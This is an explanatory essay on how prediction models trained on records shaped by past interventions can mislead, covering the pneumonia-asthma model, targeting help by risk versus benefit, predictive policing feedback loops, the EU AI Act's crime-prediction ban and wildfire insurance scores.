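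Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients in the records. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well enough to produce this difference. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project also thought that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek care sooner.

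The model had estimated E[Y | X], the risk of patients who received the usual care. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needed E[Y(0) | X], the risk if they were treated as outpatients. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they go home and 5% die in intensive care, and doctors send 95% of them to intensive care and the rest home. The recorded death rate is then 5.75%. A hospital that sent all these patients home because of that figure would see 20% of them die.

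As with the county predictor, a test on held-back records would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma rule would have made the predictions more accurate.

The researchers found the rule before any clinical trial, so it never decided a patient's care. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, 86% of the time, the network gave a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, did so 77% of the time. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew of ways to remove it, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could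 correct this by changing one number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tested, and it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had not noticed. They suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

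Repairing such a model takes knowledge from outside the data. An expert can delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But if nearly all asthma patients received intensive care, the records contain little evidence of how high their risk would be at home. Deleting the term may also fail to remove the whole pattern, because the model has other inputs, such as wheezing, that are likely to be correlated with asthma.

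Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get, and its forecast does not change that care.

Past help can distort a ranking of places in the same way. If the shelters that Elmore County, Alabama, opened for the 2023 tornado saved lives, a program trained on deaths alone could rate the county as safe and move its shelter money elsewhere.

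Records can also make people look more at risk than they are. If a court started sending reminders or offering other support after the records were made, a model trained on them will overestimate how many defendants get into trouble. Koepke and Robinson, whom Liu and colleagues cite, call these "zombie predictions". One remedy is to predict outcomes separately with and without the help, so that the predictions stay valid when the amount of help changes.

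### Four people and two radios

Even a perfect estimate of baseline risk can put people in the wrong order. Suppose a town has two weather radios and four residents who need one. The radios wake people at night when a tornado is coming. The table gives invented numbers for each person's chance of dying if a tornado hits at night.

| Person | Situation | Without a radio | With a radio | Reduction |
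|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Mobile home, shelter 20 minutes away | 10% | 9.8% | 0.2 points |
| Bill | Mobile home, shelter 10 minutes away | 8% | 7% | 1 point |
| Carol | Mobile home, shelter next door | 6% | 3% | 3 points |
| Dan | House with a basement | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

Ann has the highest baseline risk but the smallest benefit, because she could not reach the shelter in time even if a radio woke her. Dan has the lowest risk and the largest benefit. Choosing by risk gives the radios to Ann and Bill, which reduces the expected number of deaths by 0.012. Giving them to Carol and Dan reduces it by 0.07. Even drawing two names at random would reduce it by 0.041 on average, more than choosing by risk does.

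The order depends on the type of help. If the town could instead install safe rooms that cut everybody's risk to 1%, the reductions would be 9, 7, 5 and 4 points, the same order as the risks. Liu and colleagues discuss a Los Angeles County program that offers cash to people it predicts will become homeless. If the payments are large enough to prevent homelessness for almost anyone, the program only needs to predict who would otherwise lose their home.

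### The student-aid reminders

American students have to reapply for federal financial aid every year. In 2017, the City University of New York and the nonprofit ideas42 ran an experiment with 25,167 community college students who had not renewed their applications by February. A randomly chosen half received extra emails and texts encouraging them to file by 30 June. The messages raised the share who filed on time by 6.4 percentage points, from about 37% to 43%. A larger experiment in 2018 found an increase of 12.1 points.

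In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) used the 2017 data to ask what would have happened if the university had been able to send reminders to only half the students. They compared ways of choosing that half.

To choose by risk, the researchers trained a model on students who had received no reminders, predicted each student's chance of filing without one, and picked the students with the lowest chances. To choose by benefit, they used a causal forest, which combines thousands of decision trees. An ordinary decision tree splits people into groups with different outcomes, while a causal tree splits them so that the difference in outcomes between reminded and unreminded students varies as much as possible from group to group.

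They could test any such rule on the existing data because reminders had been assigned at random. About half of the students a rule would pick had been reminded, and about half of those it would leave out had not. The results of the students whose treatment matched the rule, suitably weighted, show what would have happened under it. The researchers always fitted the models on one part of the data and tested them on another.

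| Who gets reminders | Share filing by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% |
| The half least likely to file | About 38.5% |
| A random half | About 40% |
| The half with the highest benefit, by causal forest | 41.2% |
| The half with the highest benefit, by a simpler model | About 42% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most achieved less than a third of the increase from reminding everyone. Reminding a random half of all students would achieve about half of that increase. Using a causal forest to choose whom to remind achieved 68% of it, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 77%.

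The messages seem to have worked best on students who were already close to filing. The effect was smaller for students who had left college before the messages went out. Targeting the half of students most likely to file would have worked well, but Athey and colleagues stress that this was not obvious in advance. Before the experiment, there was a plausible case for starting with either half.

The simpler model in the table did best, with about 75% of the full gain. It takes the predicted chance of filing without a reminder and assumes that reminders shift everybody's odds by the same factor:

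P(files) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(x) − β × t))

Here t is 1 for a student who gets reminders and 0 for one who doesn't, α(x) depends on the student's characteristics, and β is the same for everyone. The formula gives the largest benefits to students whose chance of filing is near 50%. If β were 0.3, for example, reminders would raise a 5% chance of filing by 1.6 points, a 50% chance by 7.4 points and a 95% chance by 1.2 points. The best rule therefore did use predictions of risk, but finding it required the experiment, which showed how risk and benefit were related.

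This pattern may not hold for stronger forms of help. A text message still leaves the student to fill in the form alone, while an adviser who filled it in with them might help most the students who are least likely to file.

### Customers, hospital patients and job seekers

Companies trying to keep customers face the same choice, and they usually send offers to those with the highest predicted chance of leaving. According to Athey and colleagues, *Retention futility* (Ascarza, 2018) found that this did considerably worse than choosing customers by the estimated effect of the offer. Later marketing studies found similar results. In medicine, Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) compared treating high blood pressure in the patients at highest risk with treating it in those who would benefit most.

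A study of hospital readmissions estimated a large gain from choosing patients by how much they would benefit, but its evidence was weaker. Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California ran a program to support patients after they left hospital. A case manager met them before they went home, phoned them within two days, helped arrange a doctor's appointment and kept calling for a month. Patients qualified if their predicted chance of an unplanned readmission or death within 30 days was at least 25%.

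In *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020), Marafino, Schuler and colleagues estimated how much the program helped each patient, using records of about 1.5 million hospital stays from before and after it began. The benefit appeared largest for patients with a predicted risk of about 15% to 35%, and it shrank toward zero at higher risk. The existing rule used about 40,000 interventions a year to prevent an estimated 1,246 readmissions. By choosing the fifth of patients with the highest estimated benefit within each band of risk, the hospitals could prevent 2,478 with almost the same number of interventions.

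The study's summary reports a larger effect, nearly four times as many readmissions prevented, but much of the difference comes from a larger program. In that comparison, the new rule has 102,534 interventions to assign, more than two and a half times as many as the old rule.

Even the twofold gain is uncertain. No patient below the 25% threshold had received the program, so the model extrapolated the program's effect on them from higher-risk patients. Marafino and colleagues also calculated the number of prevented readmissions by adding up the model's predictions for the patients it had picked, so the regressional form of Goodhart's law probably inflates the total. The student-aid study avoided this problem by testing its rules on the actual results of other students.

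In an American program for unemployed workers, states predicted how long each person would draw unemployment benefits and required those predicted to draw them the longest to attend training and job-search services. Black and colleagues (2003) built a model that predicted this better than earlier ones. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2003 study found that the predicted time was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. When the two are unrelated, a more accurate prediction does not improve the choice of whom to help. This may also be one reason why systems such as Wisconsin's dropout warnings can predict well without improving results.

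### Why benefit is hard to estimate

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) found less clear evidence against ranking by risk in five randomized trials than these examples might suggest. The trials tested capital grants for very poor families in India, job training in the United States, licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small kindergarten classes in Tennessee.

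People at higher risk appeared to benefit somewhat more in most of the trials, although in the job-training trial benefit did not appear to vary with risk. Choosing people by risk therefore tended to do better than choosing at random. But the confidence intervals for the two methods overlapped in all five trials, so no single trial shows a clear advantage for ranking by risk.

Ranking by predicted benefit clearly beat ranking by risk only in the trial of small classes. It also tended to do better in the job training trial, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The other three trials showed no clear difference.

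One reason is that estimating a benefit takes far more data than estimating a risk. With data on 200 similar students who got no reminder, a program can estimate their filing rate with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 3.4 percentage points. To estimate the benefit of reminders from 200 students, it has to compare 100 who got them with 100 who didn't, and the standard error rises to about 6.9 points, more than the reminders' average effect in 2017. To rank students by benefit, a program has to detect even smaller differences. Athey and colleagues estimated that students with above-average predicted effects gained about three to five points more than the others.

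Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by ranking people by benefit estimates that used their own results in the trial. With this information, ranking by benefit clearly did better in all five trials. No real program could do this, because it would need to know the results before deciding whom to help. A person's result also includes luck, so the simulation may exaggerate what even an excellent model could achieve.

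Sharma and Wilder also tested whether biased data would make ranking by benefit less effective. They removed up to 40% of the records, taking out treated people who had done well and untreated people who had done badly, which made the treatment look less effective. In the simulation, ranking by benefit still did at least as well as ranking by risk when the goal was the largest total gain. They conclude that large administrative datasets may be more useful for choosing whom to help than people have thought, even without randomization.

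That conclusion depends on the kind of bias. A ranking based on data like the emergency manager's log, in which opening the storm shelter appeared to cause deaths, could put the people who would gain most from help at the bottom.

Ranking by risk is also more practical, because an agency can estimate risk from records it already has, before the help exists. Estimating benefit well usually requires giving the help to some people and withholding it from others. This takes time, and some agencies consider it unethical.

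### Helping the worst-off as a goal

Some agencies do not aim for the largest total gain, perhaps because they believe that people in the worst situation have the strongest claim to help, even if it changes less for them. Liu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate reason to rank by baseline risk, but they want agencies to state it openly and discuss the trade-offs. In the unemployment program, giving priority to people with the longest expected time out of work could be fair to those who are worst off, even if others would find jobs faster with the same services.

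A town can combine the two aims by multiplying each person's benefit by a weight that rises with their risk. In the radio example, Ann would get a radio before Dan only if the town valued a reduction in her risk more than 20 times as much as an equal reduction in his. No weight would put her first if the radio did nothing to reduce her risk.

Sharma and Wilder calculated how large such weights would need to be in the five trials, comparing people at the 75th percentile of risk with people at the 25th. Where ranking by benefit was effective at all, a policymaker usually had to value gains for the higher-risk people at least 4.5 times as much before ranking by risk did better. In some of the trials, including the grants in India, no extra weight was necessary because the benefit estimates from real data were too poor for ranking by benefit to outperform ranking by risk.

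This method still evaluates a choice by its results. Someone might instead hold that a person in great need has a right to help regardless of how much it achieves. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their comparison does not address this view, and that ranking directly by vulnerability may be more appropriate under it.

An agency that ranks by need still has to measure need correctly. The cost of care, or the survival rate of patients who were already in intensive care, would be as wrong a measure for it as for an agency that ranks by benefit. Many American cities chose whom to house first with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which scores how vulnerable a homeless person is. Later evaluations suggested that it understated some people's vulnerability, and its developer, OrgCode, announced that agencies should phase it out.

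### Supervised release in Cook County

A person awaiting trial in the United States may go free, stay in jail or be released with conditions, which is called supervised release. In Cook County, Illinois, the condition is electronic monitoring. For a time, the county used a chart that recommended supervised release for defendants with high scores on the Public Safety Assessment, which predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released without conditions. The chart therefore ranked people by baseline risk, or an estimate of it, since arrest records are an imperfect measure of crime.

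Liu and colleagues used county data to estimate how much supervised release changed the chance of missing court. Within each racial group, the reduction was on average somewhat larger for people at higher risk, so a risk cutoff would tend to select the people for whom supervised release made the most difference. But the average reduction was larger for non-Hispanic White defendants than for Black or White Hispanic defendants.

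A single risk cutoff for everyone could therefore select a high-risk Black defendant for whom monitoring changes little and pass over a lower-risk White defendant for whom it changes more. To prevent as many missed court dates as possible with a limited number of places, the county would have to select defendants by how much monitoring would reduce their risk of missing court.

These estimates are only illustrative. They assume judges always follow the chart, but real judges have wide discretion. Other differences between the defendants might explain the gap between racial groups. Liu and colleagues say the data are not enough to recommend a policy without a closer study of who responds to monitoring and why.

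Unlike a weather radio or a reminder, monitoring can also harm the person who receives it. It restricts people who have not been convicted, and closer surveillance can catch more technical violations, which may leave them worse off. Measuring the benefit only by missed court dates leaves out these harms. Liu and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks high-risk defendants deserve more scrutiny should defend that view on moral grounds, rather than assume that more scrutiny is also the most efficient policy.

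## Policing by predicted location

To decide where officers should patrol when they aren't answering calls, some police departments use software that predicts where the next crimes will happen based on past crime reports. The best-known product, PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021), used the type, place and time of past crimes to rank places by predicted risk. The resulting patrols could then change the crime records from which the software learned.

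### From crime reports to a list of boxes

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe PredPol's method, which comes from the study of earthquakes. The program divides a city into squares 150 meters wide. Each square has a predicted crime rate that jumps after a crime and then fades, as the risk of aftershocks does after an earthquake. Statisticians call this a self-exciting point process. The predicted rate in square n at time t is

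λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θ × ω × exp(−ω × (t − tᵢ)), summed over all earlier crimes i in the square.

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how fast the extra risk fades. Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. One day after a burglary, the predicted rate is 0.02 + 0.018 = 0.038 burglaries a day, almost double the background rate. After 30 days, the extra risk has fallen to 0.001 burglaries a day.

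To fit the formula, the program starts with a guess at the three quantities. It then calculates the probability that each recorded crime was triggered by an earlier one, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the values barely change.

The formula doesn't identify a cause. A square may have a high background rate because of an unlit parking lot, or because its residents report every theft. A second burglary may follow the first because the same burglar came back, or because a different burglar found the same broken lock. The prediction can be equally good in all these cases, but the police would need to respond differently to each.

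In the Los Angeles trial that Mohler and colleagues ran, the program re-estimated the crime rate for each map square at four every morning, using the past 365 days of crime reports. It listed the 20 squares with the highest rates for each shift. Officers received a printed map at roll call, and their commanders encouraged them to use any free time to "get in the box". Officers could decide for themselves what to do there.

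The program's list of boxes changed slowly. In the Southwest Division, 97% of the boxes were on the list again the next day, and 62% were there 30 days later. So the program mostly picked long-standing trouble spots, with some adjustment for recent crimes. A human analyst doing the same job chose boxes by following the latest crimes, and only 27% of the analyst's boxes recurred the next day.

### When patrols produce the records

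An officer in a box may scare off a burglar, or may notice a crime that nobody would have reported. Either way, the patrol changes the data the program learns from the next day, creating a feedback loop between the program's predictions and its data. The formula above has no term for patrols, and Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and locations to later versions.

Patrols can bias crime records in opposite directions. If patrols deter burglars, the squares they cover will look safer than they would be without the police, just as intensive care made the pneumonia patients with asthma look safe. Patrols may also uncover crimes, which would make those squares look more dangerous than others with the same amount of crime.

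*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to study how police discover crime. A town has one police officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, colored by district. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. Crimes in the other district are not recorded.

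Suppose crime is equally common in districts A and B, but the old records contain six crimes in A and four in B. The officer should divide the days equally. Instead, A's long-run share of patrols is random and follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. Its average is 60%, the same as A's share of the old records, and A has a 75% chance of getting more than half of the patrols in the long run. Further data does not correct the initial imbalance, because the officer collects it in the same uneven way.

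Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B has 52.4% of the crime, so Ensign and colleagues would want it to get 52.4% of the patrols. They prove that B's share of patrols goes to 100% instead. If the officer splits the visits equally, 52.4% of new records come from B. Once B gets 52.4% of the visits, it produces 54.8% of new records. B's share of the new records is always higher than its share of the old ones, so its share of patrols keeps growing.

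The proof concerns the very long run. With rates this close, and ignoring chance, a town that started with ten records per district would need hundreds of billions of records before B's share reached 90%. The drift is much faster if the program discards old records, as PredPol does by using only those from a limited period. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

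The correction discards a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled districts. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is the other district's color. Suppose the officer makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B over 1,000 days.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of finding a crime on a visit | 10% | 11% |
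| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Chance of keeping a record | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept, on average | 9 | 9.9 |

The raw records make A look about eight times as bad as B. The records that remain have the correct ratio of 10 to 11, but most of the data from A is wasted. A department could instead keep every record and divide each count by the share of visits. That gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 for A and 11 / 0.1 = 110 for B, which is the same ratio.

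Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby, and their reports weaken the loop considerably. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and both follow the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols in the long run instead of 56.7%. When they simulated PredPol's own algorithm, patrol shares varied wildly from run to run, and adding residents' reports did not fix this. After they filtered the discovered crimes, the shares fluctuated around the correct values.

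The correction assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in each district. If people in one district rarely call the police, many of its crimes go unrecorded, and discarding patrol records from the other district does not recover them. The urn model also leaves out deterrence, so it shows how a runaway loop could arise but not how often one does.

### Drug crime in Oakland

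People who buy drugs usually have no reason to call the police, unlike burglary victims, so drug records depend heavily on where officers look. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with an estimate of how many drug users lived in each part of the city. They made the estimate by applying the results of a national health survey to an artificial population they had created to match Oakland's demographics.

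Recorded drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm mostly flagged areas where the records already overstated drug crime. If the police had followed its predictions, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

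In a second simulation, police observed 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and those crimes went back into the data. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the rest kept growing. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the gap can grow, but not how large it would be in a real department.

In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a group that analyzes human rights data, Lum answers several objections to the study. One is that people do not always use drugs where they live, so a map of users' homes could be a poor guide to drug crime. Lum replies that most drug use takes place indoors, often in private homes, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than selling. That makes the comparison reasonable, but the artificial population still relies on national survey rates that may not fit every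 Oakland neighborhood.

Another objection is that PredPol did not predict drug crime. The company told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it left drugs out because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good reason, and it agrees with Lum and Isaac's finding about the records. Lum answers that the study used drug crime because a health survey measures drug use independently of police records, and that any crime record reflects police attention to an area and residents' willingness to report. But the size of the bias in drug records cannot be applied to burglary or car theft.

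PredPol's founders published their own check two years later, using data from Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), they found that people of color made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it can't show that either was fair, since both worked from police records.

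Evidence from 11 police departments counts against a strong feedback loop, at least for arrests. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) recounts an earlier comparison of predictions and arrests in these departments. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. If predictions had brought in officers who then made extra arrests, the rates should have been higher on days with a prediction. But officers may have been ignoring the predictions, which would also explain the equal rates.

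### The trial in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested the software against human analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the program and an analyst each made a map of boxes, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. Neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds of map. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

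The researchers first compared how well the maps predicted crime, without using them to direct patrols, in one Los Angeles division and two in Kent, England. In Kent, the target crimes also included violence and criminal damage. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes.

| Division | Land inside the boxes | Program | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
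| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The program did better in all three, and the differences were statistically significant. Boxes covering about a thousandth of Maidstone contained almost a tenth of its crime, but more than 90% of crimes happened outside them.

The trial's most prominent result is a 7.4% reduction in crime. Mohler and colleagues estimated it by regressing each day's crime count on the minutes officers spent in the boxes. With the program's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week than the estimated 58.2 if officers spent no time in the boxes. The estimated effect with the analysts' maps was about half as large and was not statistically significant. The 7.4% is therefore a reduction relative to no directed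 patrols, not relative to patrols using the analysts' maps.

The comparison may be confounded because the random draw chose only the map, while the amount of patrol depended on how much free time officers had. On a day with little crime, officers answer fewer calls and can spend longer in the boxes, so patrol time and low crime would go together even if the patrols deterred nobody. The random draw makes days with the two maps comparable, but not days with different amounts of patrol.

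This confounder should affect both maps about equally, so the difference between their estimated effects is more informative. The estimates were 0.98 and 0.47 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes. The difference of 0.51 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be chance. The simplest randomized comparison is between total crime on the two kinds of day. According to the published counts, Foothill had 5.58 crimes a day with the program's map and 5.60 with the analyst's, and North Hollywood had 8.7 and 8.9. These differences could also easily be chance. The trial gives good evidence that the program predicted crime better than the analysts, but weak evidence that using it prevented more crime.

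The researchers also had a stake in the result. Two of the seven had founded PredPol, three others served on its board of advisors, and the remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial. They disclosed these ties in the paper, but an outside evaluation would carry more weight.

### Shreveport and Plainfield

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model to estimate the chance of a property crime in the next month for each square 400 feet wide, using past crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season. In 2012, three randomly chosen districts sent overtime patrols to squares with a predicted chance above 40%, while three similar districts sent theirs to places where property crimes had recently clustered. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell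 more in the districts that used the predictions.

Both groups directed patrols to hot spots, so the result concerns only whether a predictive map improves on an ordinary one, not whether such patrols are useful. The two maps may have been too similar to make a difference, since the predicted hot spots changed so little that the police switched from recalculating them weekly to monthly.

RAND also points out that any effect was hard to detect with only six districts and low, erratic crime counts, and that the police did not carry out the plan as designed. The monthly meetings to agree on tactics never took place, and the hours spent on the program fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, while effort was still high, two of the three districts in the program had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts. The same commander ran both, chose officers for their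 skills and had them question people about local burglaries and thefts. The third district had fewer officer hours and concentrated on drugs and truancy, and its crime did not change significantly. The tactics may have mattered more than the map, but two districts over four months are too little evidence to tell.

Plainfield, New Jersey, is a cleaner test of prediction because its police hardly used the software they had bought, so deterrence cannot explain why a predicted crime did not happen. From February to December 2018, Geolitica made 23,760 predictions for the city, each for one type of crime, one shift and one box about 500 feet wide. Officers visited the box during the shift in only 129 cases, and officials said even those visits were coincidences.

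In the analysis behind the news story *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type was reported in the predicted place during the predicted shift. It found that 0.6% of robbery and aggravated assault predictions were correct, and 0.1% of burglary predictions.

The success rates were low partly because the crimes were rare. There were 5,722 unpatrolled predictions of robbery or assault but 139 reports of those crimes. If each crime had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been only 2.4%. The corresponding maximum for burglary is about 1.1%. Both maximums are approximate because some crimes matched more than one prediction.

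Of the 336 crimes of the predicted types, 34 (10%) fell inside a matching box, including 20 of 139 robberies and assaults and 8 of 116 burglaries. This share is easier to compare with other results, but The Markup considers it less useful because police want to know whether visiting a box is likely to be worthwhile. The Markup describes the predictions as slightly better than throwing darts at a map, although it did not calculate how many crimes would have fallen inside the same number of random boxes.

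The police may not have needed the software to find these places. In Seattle, half of all reported crimes over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Elgin, Illinois, stopped using the software. Its police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from their own experience.

### What a patrol changes

There is better evidence for sending more police to known hot spots than for predicting new ones. In a Philadelphia experiment summarized by Mohler and colleagues, researchers ranked places by crime over the previous three years and chose 120 hot spots. They paired hot spots that were next to each other in the ranking and randomly selected one of each pair for foot patrols, 16 hours a day, five days a week. The patrolled places had 23% fewer crimes than the others. In an earlier experiment, Lawrence Sherman and David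 Weisburd aimed for three hours of patrol a day at small clusters of addresses and also found less crime and disorder.

The comparison group is important because places chosen because they had a bad year tend to have a better one next, whatever the police do. Both halves of each pair in Philadelphia would have had this improvement, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Random selection also let the experiment measure P(crime | do(patrol)) directly, without anyone having to know whether crime gathered in these places because of a bar, a bus stop or a gang. The experiment can't show whether another action would have worked better, or whether a few hours of patrol would achieve what 16 did.

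Deterrence is one likely explanation for the reductions. Mohler and colleagues describe an offender who lives or works near a box, sees an officer and decides to lie low. Patrols can also reduce crime by leading to arrests, and the total number of crimes does not show whether deterrence or arrests caused the drop. Some evidence suggests that a patrol's effect lasts only about two hours. If so, the police have to keep returning, because whatever made the place attractive to offenders is still there.

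Offenders might also move to another street, taking the risk with them. Mohler and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that this displacement is incomplete, so hot-spot patrols produce a net reduction in crime. Some studies even found less crime in the area around the patrolled places, an effect called diffusion of benefits. The Los Angeles trial counted crime across whole divisions, so it would still have counted a burglary if the burglar moved from a box to a nearby street. It would have missed the burglary if he crossed into the next division. A burglar who waited a day could have distorted the comparison between the maps.

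A longer-lasting solution would change the conditions that produce the crime. Mohler and colleagues mention treating drug dependency, improving relations between the police and residents, and altering buildings and streets. For example, the police might get a landlord to replace a broken lock, and the new lock would keep working after they left. A predicted box doesn't show which remedy a place needs, so someone has to investigate.

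An experiment on such problem-solving has to vary what the police do in comparable places. Anthony Braga and Brenda Bond did this in 34 hot spots grouped into 17 matched pairs, with problem-solving at one member of each pair and routine patrol at the other. The Los Angeles trial instead varied the places and left the tactics to the officers, so it could be used to compare ways of choosing boxes but not to determine what the police should do inside them.

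Patrols may not prevent the most crime in the map squares where the most crime is predicted. A passing patrol car may prevent less crime in a square with many burglaries behind locked doors than in one with less crime overall, where thieves break into parked cars in plain view.

### After Geolitica, and the law in Europe

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the code behind Geolitica's predictions, so the Plainfield results are weak evidence of how accurate SoundThinking's own product is. They do show that a department may pay for a prediction system and rarely use it, so a contract doesn't reliably indicate how officers patrol.

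European law treats predictions about places differently from predictions about people. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act prohibits some assessments of the risk that a particular person will commit a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers assessments based solely on profiling or personality, so it does not outlaw crime prediction in general.

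The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published on 4 February 2025, place location-based crime prediction outside the Act's ban. The law firm Freshfields notes an exception for systems that use location data to profile a person. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are not binding and applying the ban requires assessing each case.

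A program that ranks streets by past burglaries therefore falls outside the ban, even if its records reflect where the police used to patrol. The exception matters when a location is used to judge someone who lives there. In 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing crimes. Lum and Isaac report that he was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" that the police had drawn up by analyzing locations and arrests. In Europe, the legality of such a list would depend on whether it relied solely on profiling or also on verifiable facts linking a person to a crime.

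The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under the Act's list of prohibited practices.

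## Insurance, deliveries and pipe replacement decided by address

Insurers, retailers and city governments also make decisions about people based on their addresses. They can use an address as a proxy for the slope behind a house, the people who live nearby or the age of the pipe under the front yard.

### What a wildfire score leaves out

Many American home insurers give each property a wildfire risk score, and a higher score generally means a higher premium. The California Department of Insurance's *Mitigation in Rating Plans and Wildfire Risk Models Initial Statement of Reasons* (2022) describes a scoring system that insurers often relied on. The system used only fuel (vegetation), slope and access for firefighters.

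These inputs describe how fire would behave around a house and how easily a crew could fight it, but whether the house ignites also depends on the building. In CBS News' *New state law aimed at ensuring Colorado homeowners get credit*, a fire department specialist tells a homeowner that the structure and the first 5 feet around it matter most. Ordinary window glass breaks at temperatures too low to ignite a wooden wall, vinyl siding fails at low heat, and embers easily light a juniper. Testimony to the Colorado General Assembly (2025) also mentioned wood-shake roofs and vents that let embers in. Two neighbors on the same slope can therefore have the same score but very different chances of losing their homes.

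Until California changed its rules in 2022, insurers there could ignore everything an owner did to protect a house from wildfire. Many owners testified that they had not known wildfire risk scores existed and could not appeal incorrect ones, according to United Policyholders' *State enforces nation’s first wildfire safety regulation*.

Wrong information about a building also makes the insurer's data less accurate. The California Department of Insurance gives the example of a tile roof recorded as wood shingle. Suppose 2% of shingle-roofed homes and 0.5% of tile-roofed homes burn each year, and a quarter of the homes recorded as shingle really have tile. The recorded rate for shingle will be about 1.6%. The insurer then charges the owners of the misrecorded tile roofs about three times what it should, and the owners of real shingle roofs too little.

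The Palisades and Eaton fires destroyed more than 16,000 homes in the Los Angeles area in January 2025. The state insurance department and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners projected losses if the nearly 30,000 homes inside the burned areas met a wildfire protection standard called Wildfire Prepared Home. Average annual losses would be a third lower than with the homes that stood there before the fires, according to The MortgagePoint's *Rebuilding ‘Fire-Safe’ From LA Fires Could Reduce Losses by One-Third* (2026). Two thirds of the expected losses would remain, so even a well-protected home there would be expensive to insure.

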